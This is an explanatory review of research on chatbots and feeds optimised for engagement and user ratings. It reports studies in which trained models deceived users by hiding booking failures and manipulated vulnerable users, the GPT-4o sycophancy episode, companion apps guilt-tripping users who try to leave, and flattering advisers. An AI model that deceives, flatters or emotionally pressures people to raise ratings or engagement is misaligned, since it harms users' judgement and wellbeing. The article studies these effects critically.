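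The filter often missed the problem in bookings and advice. It stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and was slightly worried about reading subtitles. When the ticket system failed, the filtered model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never question advice that built on their own doubt. The filter missed this even though the researchers had instructed it to treat hiding errors from the user as deception.

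In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024), one of the study's two lead authors, compares this to whack-a-mole. Removing one manipulative behaviour leaves the incentive in place, so another can appear that is harder to detect. However, a filter that checks replies before users see them would have blocked most of the harmful ones in therapy talk and politics, even though using it to clean the training data did not keep the model safe.

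### What the simulation can and cannot establish

Llama-3-8B is very small by 2026 standards. Williams and colleagues repeated the training on three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest more than three times Llama's size, and problematic behaviour rose significantly in those too, so the result is probably not a quirk of one model. It is still unclear whether the more thorough safety training of today's best models would prevent this behaviour, or whether their greater skill at reading people would make it easier for them to target users.

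The scenarios also rewarded manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting users who took the risky action always had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic. They wanted to find out whether such behaviour could emerge in plausible settings, and they say that only experiments in real use could establish how often it does.

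Their main answer to doubts about the simulated users is that only a few real people need to behave like them. People may reward agreement, give a thumbs-up before the bad effects arrive, or be unable to see what a system did on their behalf. This is a good answer to the complaint that most people would never reward encouragement to take heroin. But the simulated gameable users were unusually consistent, since they always approved of validation and never of anything else, and every conversation received a rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot. If gameable users made up 2% of the population and reacted at that rate, about two messages in 100,000 would carry the signal that teaches a model to target them. A very large service would still gather many such messages, but its model would be trained on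 them alongside everyone else's much noisier ratings.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and, with scenarios like these, ethically doubtful. They cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback could teach models to convince people that wrong answers were right. The people in that study were evaluators rating answers, and a model usually has no information about its evaluators. Williams and colleagues infer that ordinary users would be easier to manipulate, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about them. The inference is reasonable for deception but less so for encouraging an addiction, which is very different from misleading someone about an answer.

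The study also did not produce slow manipulation, in which a coach gradually makes its user dependent. When the researchers extended conversations to as many as ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour increased little compared with one or two exchanges. They expect better training methods to remove this obstacle.

### Training and selection with real users

Meta ran a larger experiment, with real people, on training a chatbot to earn heart reactions. The company trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, about nine times the size of the one Williams and colleagues used. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, and two were also rewarded for replies that a second model predicted would earn a heart. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users of Meta's chatbot. Hearts rose by 9.7% in the version trained with a small weight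 on predicted hearts and by 28% in the one trained with a larger weight.

The harmful effects were similar to those in the simulation but milder. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell in both versions. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for turning them down. Meta's researchers tried filtering such cases out of its training data, but this barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

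This suggests that training on real user reactions can make a model less safe, and that a competing reward can limit the effect. It doesn't show manipulation, because users may have just enjoyed a more cheerful chatbot. Average scores for helpfulness and safety also would not reveal whether a small group was getting worse advice. However, the hearts clustered in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, so some of the users who shaped this signal most had formed an attachment to the chatbot.

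Chai Research had worked on companion chatbots directly two years earlier. Irvine and colleagues started with a chatbot trained on novels, because training on ordinary conversation data had made replies bland. They then trained a second model to rank the chatbot's draft replies, using star ratings and user behaviour, such as whether people wrote back or asked for a different reply. The more of this data they used, the longer people talked. With 24 million examples, even a very small ranking model lengthened conversations by 50%. The best system lengthened them by up to 70%, and the gains had not levelled off. Retention rose by more than 30% in tests that followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

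Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back. Their four measures were conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention. None of these records whether users felt better or worse afterwards, whether the characters gave good advice, or whether the people who stayed longest were enjoying themselves or struggling to leave.

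The method also limits how much manipulation the system could have produced. Choosing the best of four drafts can make any kind of reply at most four times as common, so if 1% of drafts were guilt trips, at most about 4% of the messages users saw could be. The loop in the simulation had no such limit, because each round started from a model that the previous round had changed. Irvine and colleagues planned to remove the limit by repeatedly retraining both the chatbot and the ranking model on new conversations.

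Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, a widow blamed her husband's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot from Chai. The researchers suggest only that training for engagement could have contributed. But companion apps also attract lonely and distressed people, so tragedies would probably be more common among their users whatever the companies optimised for.

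### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a mainstream product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It launched the new version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns,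 and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's account of these events is first-hand and unflattering, so there is little reason to doubt it. The company is more tentative about the cause, which it describes as a weakened main reward signal. It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings by training the same update without them and comparing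 the two models, but it does not report doing so.

OpenAI's account doesn't describe the episode as manipulation either. Urging someone to act on impulse fits the definition because it works against their reasoning, but clumsy praise that a user sees through does not. OpenAI gives no figures for how often either occurred or how many people it affected. There is also no sign that the model singled out vulnerable users, and the sycophancy was noticeable enough for the company to recognise it within three days.

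OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help when users enjoy flattery at first but are later disappointed by it, but users who have come to depend on a chatbot may also report long-term satisfaction with it.

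## What do engagement-ranked social media feeds show?

There is more evidence from real users about social media feeds, which companies have long ranked by engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. Comparisons with feeds ordered in other ways provide strong evidence that this ranking changes what people see, and moderate evidence, mostly from one platform, that it departs from what people say they want. It is less clear whether the ranking changes people themselves, because some experiments found small effects and others found none.

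### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of code that X published in August 2026. A model trained on past behaviour then makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as how likely this person is to like it, reply to it or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and, after some adjustments, sorts the posts by their totals:

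$$\text{score}(u, p) = \sum_{k} w_k \, P(k \mid u, p)$$

Here $P(k \mid u, p)$ is the probability that user $u$ reacts to post $p$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight for that reaction. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists the August weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. The report weight applies to the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, so it doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes. That chance is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like.

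Suppose Dana follows a runner who posted a race photo and a commentator who wrote a post mocking people who quit their jobs. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are X's except for one changed in the last row.

| | Race photo | Sneer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Dana likes it | 20% | 4% |
| Chance that she replies | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that she taps "not interested" | 0.05% | 0.2% |
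| Score when a reply has a weight of 5 | 0.128 | 0.184 |
| Score when a reply has a weight of 1 | 0.088 | −0.016 |

With X's weights, the sneer comes first, although Dana is five times as likely to like the photo. If the company cut the reply weight below about 3.6, the photo would come first, without any change in Dana or the posts. The score also counts angry and grateful replies equally.

Companies adjust these weights often. Twitter kept its formula separate from the rest of its code in 2023 for this reason, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads the latest code and reports that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026. Mick also reports that X had begun labelling posts that fish for replies. The labels are meant to stop predicted replies from counting in those posts' favour,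 but Mick could not confirm that this change was live. If it is, X is fixing its signal much as Composer's developers did, after people found ways to raise the score that the company didn't intend.

### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of Twitter's ranking, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

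A chronological feed already reflects which accounts a person chose to follow, so if their engagement-ranked feed is angrier, a taste for following angry people can't fully explain it. The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
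| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and people presumably return to what makes them feel good. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study captured each feed at a single moment.

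Other studies find that ranking changes the content of a feed, though not always in the same direction. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that X's algorithmic and chronological feeds offered the same users. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. By contrast, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that on Facebook and Instagram the chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content. Facebook's chronological feed did contain less uncivil content, which fits the Twitter result. The political or emotional slant of an engagement-ranked feed therefore depends on the ranking weights, on what people post and on what they react to.

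### Whether people want what they engage with

Participants in the Twitter study slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter had found in its own tests that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. In this study, then, engagement and stated preference diverged on political tweets, while for other tweets the ranking did a passable job of finding what people said they wanted.

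Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a wider gap when they asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. They compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts leaned the other way (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, whose correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

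Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the match was much weaker for replies, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave them up to 27 times the weight of likes. Repeatedly arguing with posts they dislike could therefore lead the algorithm to show people more of them. The researchers have not run a causal test of this loop, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people.

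One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side, since it had only about twenty tweets and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. Even so, the simulation suggests that people who can choose their feed will partly choose posts that confirm their views.

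Stated preferences are not necessarily a better guide than behaviour. Economists often trust behaviour more, because people may give survey answers that flatter them and then act differently. A gap between the two does not prove manipulation. Dana might reply to the sneer because she has a good answer to it, and still prefer a feed without it. The gap shows only that a high engagement score is not evidence of consent, but that is enough to undermine a company's defence that users like its ranking.

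### Whether feeds change the people who use them

Three sets of experiments have tested whether feed ranking affects political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Meta researchers and independent academics changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In one of these experiments, Guess and colleagues moved people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed, so some switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) kept X's algorithm but moved particular posts up or down.

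| | Guess and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and year | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 | X, 2024 |
| Change to the feed | Algorithm off | Algorithm on or off | Fewer or more hostile political posts |
| Length of the change | 3 months | About 7 weeks | 1 week |
| Feelings about the other party | No significant change | No significant change | About 2 degrees warmer or colder on a 100-degree scale |
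| Views on issues and current events | No significant change | More conservative when switched on, no change when switched off | Not a main outcome |

In the Meta study, people whose feeds were no longer ranked by the algorithm spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not measurably change. A companion study by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reached the conclusion in its title. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the project showed the limits of changing news-feed algorithms to depolarise attitudes.

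Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching an algorithm off might reveal so little. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed their experiment had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched the algorithm on became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of policy and news questions. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off did not shift comparably in the other direction.

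The researchers trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, who would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched it off again. By the end, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiments removed the algorithm only after it had changed which accounts people followed. But people who seek out a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default, perhaps in how they respond to new material. Adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality.

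Differences between platforms probably matter too. X's algorithm promoted conservative content in 2023, so its effects could accumulate in one direction, whereas an algorithm that promotes both sides might not change the average view. It is also unclear whether X's slant came from users' reactions or the company's choices, since outsiders can measure a slant without being able to tell whether anyone intended it. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects like those they found depend on an owner's preferences, but they also cite earlier research that found a right-wing slant in Twitter's ranking well before Elon Musk bought the company.

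The choice of outcome explains the experiments' different results better than their length does, since the longest found no change in attitudes and the shortest found one. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party are long-standing and stable, and seven weeks of X's algorithm changed neither. Opinions about that summer's news shifted more easily.

Piccardi and colleagues did shift people's feelings about the other party, probably because they changed only the posts most likely to affect those feelings. In the feeds of 1,256 participants, a language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. One treatment group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group and felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. Another saw 23% more and felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term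 trend in American polarisation, but the warming could have been as small as 0.2 degrees or as large as 4.1. When the researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended, the effects on anger and sadness had faded, so the warmth may not have lasted either.

The experiments show that ranking can shift some attitudes slightly, at least on X. They don't show that feeds turn people into partisans. They may also miss a slower effect, because each experiment on X changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting what the algorithm rewarded.

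### What carries over to tutors, coaches and companions

The scoring method is the part of social media feeds that applies most directly to chatbots. Chai's app ranked a chatbot's draft replies much as X ranks posts, and a company that trains a chatbot on users' reactions similarly chooses how much each reaction counts. If Dana's AI coach upsets her and she writes three messages defending herself, the coach's reply will score well if the score is based on the number of messages she sends.

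A feed can promote only what somebody has already written, and it is unlikely to contain a post about Dana's particular fear of failing in a new job. A chatbot can write that message, read her answer and try another approach a moment later. She has also asked for the chatbot's advice, whereas she didn't ask for most of what she sees in a feed. On the other hand, posts come from real people whose approval she may care about, and following them keeps their posts in her feed for months. These differences could give a chatbot more influence over a personal decision, but we can't calculate how much from them. The 2-degree change on X is neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a coach could do.

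Asking people what they want would make a feed less angry, because people engage with many political posts that they would rather not see. This remedy does not carry over well to chatbots, because a chatbot that gives people what they say they like may flatter them. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, and OpenAI thought its thumbs ratings had probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The simulated Twitter feed had a mild version of the same fault when it removed posts that criticised the reader's own side.

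Users might also struggle to notice the steering. In the reranking experiment, almost three-quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. But that figure includes the control groups, whose feeds were unchanged, so it doesn't measure how many people with reranked feeds noticed. The researchers could measure the effect because they had an unaltered feed for comparison. Dana's coach has no equivalent of a chronological feed, because every version of it reflects somebody's choices about training and instructions. The useful comparison is therefore between versions, and usually only the developer or operator can make it.

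## What happens to people who use AI tutors, companions and advisers?

Researchers outside the companies can build their own chatbots and randomly assign people to different versions. These experiments show that a tutor that gives out answers can leave students worse at mathematics, clingy replies to a goodbye keep people chatting, and a flattering adviser makes people more certain they were right in an argument. Clingy replies and flattery would improve metrics that companies track, so companies have a reason to tolerate both. None of the experiments shows that a developer wanted any of these effects.

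### Tutors that give answers and tutors that give hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI tutors at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which would solve problems for them. Another used a chatbot that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints but not the answer. A third practised without AI. All three then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results relative to the group without AI.

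| Chatbot | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Hints only | 127% more | About the same |

A company that looked only at practice scores would have called both chatbots a success. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a version of the paper, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The hints largely prevented the damage, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this does not mean they improved what students could do alone.

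Other trials have found learning gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 334 university students in Berlin studied excerpts from an economics textbook. Those who could consult a GPT-4 tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those who had only the book. A third group had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor, and its smaller gain could have been due to chance, so restricting a tutor doesn't always help. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations for pupils revising for GCSE science exams with a tutor called Medly. However, 31% of the pupils dropped out before the final test, and more of them came from the group without the tutor.

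*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that early access to an AI assistant raised homework scores by 2.6 points in a university course on mathematical proof. It found no significant difference in scores on the next exam, which students took without AI.

The mixed results may depend on how much of the thinking students do themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help lowered people's later unaided performance. The loss was mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the benefit going to people who asked it to explain concepts. These participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already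 have been keener to learn. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the hint-giving tutor at random.

Students in Turkey learned less with the plain chatbot, but it did not manipulate them; it gave them the answers they asked for. The experiment also gives no evidence that the developer intended the loss of learning or profited from it. A tutoring company could profit if students came to need its product, and trials by Liu and colleagues hint at how this might happen. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), people in those trials who had used AI gave up sooner on later tasks without it. Test scores can't show whether such people go on to buy more tutoring.

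### Companions that resist a goodbye

A companion app has a more direct interest in keeping its user talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, as did more than half of the longest ones. An app can detect these goodbyes and respond to them.

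The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read each reply to the goodbye and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer if the user left, or described it physically holding the user back.

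De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. They had 1,161 American adults chat for fifteen minutes with a companion named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

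| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
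| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and the other replies often annoyed them into answering back, but they didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters included the person saying again that they wanted to leave. Many people were also polite. When Jessie said it feared being alone again, one participant reassured it that it had been more than enough.

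These replies led people to act against what they had just said they wanted, but the effect was small, since the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. A company that ran similar tests and tracked only session length would prefer any of the five tactics to a plain farewell. If it also tracked cancellations, it might drop the begging but keep the promise of one more thing, which held people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, this tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

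The study is weaker evidence about intent. Unlike the other five apps, Flourish had no paid extras and belongs to a company legally committed to public benefit. De Freitas and colleagues take its clean record as support for the idea that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. But they acknowledge not knowing whether the replies come from training, instructions or something nobody planned, or whether the designers know about them. Chai, which had openly described selecting replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random. Users create many of Character.ai's characters, so some of the possessiveness may come from a role that a user wrote.

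### Advisers that take the user's side

Flattery benefits a company in a different way, because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured both flattery's appeal and its effects on users. The study first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

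Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

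People who discussed their own conflicts with the approving chatbot afterwards rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

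Participants still rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it fair or objective. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval affected their judgement just as much. A label reminding Dana that her coach is a machine therefore probably wouldn't protect her from its flattery.

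The size of the effect is hard to interpret because every participant received either approval or disapproval. The difference between the groups may have come from approval making people more self-righteous, disapproval making them more contrite, or both. Cheng, Lee and colleagues considered a neutral chatbot but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. Apart from the letters, the experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately after a single conversation.

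Even so, this study comes closest to linking an effect on users to a benefit for the developer, because the same replies that made people less willing to reconcile also earned higher ratings. That supports OpenAI's suspicion that thumbs ratings had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. The study suggests that developers have an incentive to let chatbots flatter users, but it can't show why commercial models do so, because the researchers told the chatbot to flatter. Participants' stated intention to return also doesn't show that they would renew a subscription.

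### How often real conversations carry these risks

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to examine whether a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

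| What the conversation might distort | How this could happen | An example rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms or supplies a false picture of reality | It agrees that the government is plotting against the user |
| Value judgements | The user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | The user lets the AI make many decisions across different parts of life |

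AI models did the rating because there were too many conversations for people to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. When people rated a sample, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of theirs. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts ratings of moderate and severe as agreeing.

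Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

The risk was highest in conversations about the personal matters that people bring to coaches and companions. Counting both moderate and severe cases, at least one of the three risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health and wellness, and likewise for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

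In these conversations, the AI was more likely to agree too strongly with a user's suspicions, for instance that relatives or colleagues were conspiring against them, than to invent falsehoods, which it seldom did. In conversations about relationships, it called partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave. It also wrote romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait first. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages and rarely pushed back.

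Sharma and colleagues describe what they measured as "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot to write her resignation letter and sends it unchanged. The transcript could look the same whether she had wanted to leave for a year, and the chatbot only saved her time, or was undecided, and it may have made the decision for her. The researchers compare this potential to that of a doctor, who has power over a patient's choices and usually uses it in the patient's interest.

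Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and later wrote that the words weren't really theirs. Most users who adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot. But the rates are so low that misclassifying a few conversations in every 10,000 could also make them too high.

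### Whether ratings reward these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so a tendency to rate conversations about relationships more warmly doesn't fully explain it.

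Among conversations with signs that harm had occurred, those in which users had taken on false beliefs still scored above average. Those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements scored well below average, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. A developer that trains on thumbs ratings would therefore penalise harms only when users notice them, and otherwise reward them. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

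Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to prompt an AI to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from samples of increasing size. The share of picks that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the samples grew, so the preference model showed little preference for or against such replies.

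This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore did not favour such replies the way users appeared to. But it did not protect against them either, even though the samples included better replies. Claude Opus 4.5 judged which replies took over, and it sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, which could have hidden a small preference.

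The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. But the rise continued for months, and the people giving ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Nor does their study suggest that Anthropic wanted these outcomes. The company gains nothing obvious when a user breaks up with a partner on Claude's advice. The only link to its interests is users' thumbs-up ratings, and the preference-model test suggests that this link can be weak.

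### Weeks of use and the question of addiction

Using these systems for longer doesn't clearly make people better or worse off. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the clingy farewells, had earlier found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. But two randomised trials of sustained use cited by Sharma and colleagues, one by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues and the other by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, found no clear long-term benefit to well-being. In the second trial, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no happier for it. This adds to the concern about steering, because it means a chatbot can influence what people do even when following its advice has given them no reason to trust it.

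*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* summarises another randomised trial, which followed chatbot users for several weeks. Some people got short-term relief or companionship, but heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with greater loneliness and reliance on the chatbot. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this association doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely.

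Researchers disagree about whether to call heavy chatbot use an addiction. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating it as a possible behavioural addiction that could, in rare cases, contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. Shen (2026) studied users' own accounts of chatbot addiction and notes that critics see too little evidence of harmful consequences or impaired functioning to justify the term. Surveys don't resolve the disagreement. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes one in which 76% of 1,000 users scored as lightly to moderately dependent, but light dependence includes many harmless habits.

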